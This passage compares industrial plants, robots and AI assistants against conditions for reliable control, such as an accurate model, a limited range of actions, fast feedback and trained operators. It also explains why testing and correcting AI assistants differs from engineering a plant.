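| Reliable model | Yes, near the tested conditions | For its own body, but less so for people and unfamiliar objects | Rarely, since its actions affect people and organizations |
| Complete list of variables | Yes | No | No |
| Small range of actions | Yes, with hard limits on settings | For speed and force, but not for the choice of task | Only if developers restrict its tools |
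| Fast feedback | Usually within seconds or minutes | For movements, but not for all their consequences | Often not, since bad advice may do harm months later |
| Trained operators | Yes | In some factories, but rarely in homes | Rarely |

A robot that moves boxes in a fenced area of a warehouse meets most of these conditions, as does an assistant that can only adjust a building's heating. Each additional tool or setting makes such a system less comparable to a refinery.

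Testing is also harder outside a plant. Engineers build an industrial model by changing one input at a time, within limits the plant can tolerate, and recording what happens. A company that makes an AI assistant can't experiment this way on its users' health, finances or relationships. It can send a correction to every copy of the assistant overnight, which a carmaker often can't do with its cars, but a mistaken correction would reach every user just as quickly.
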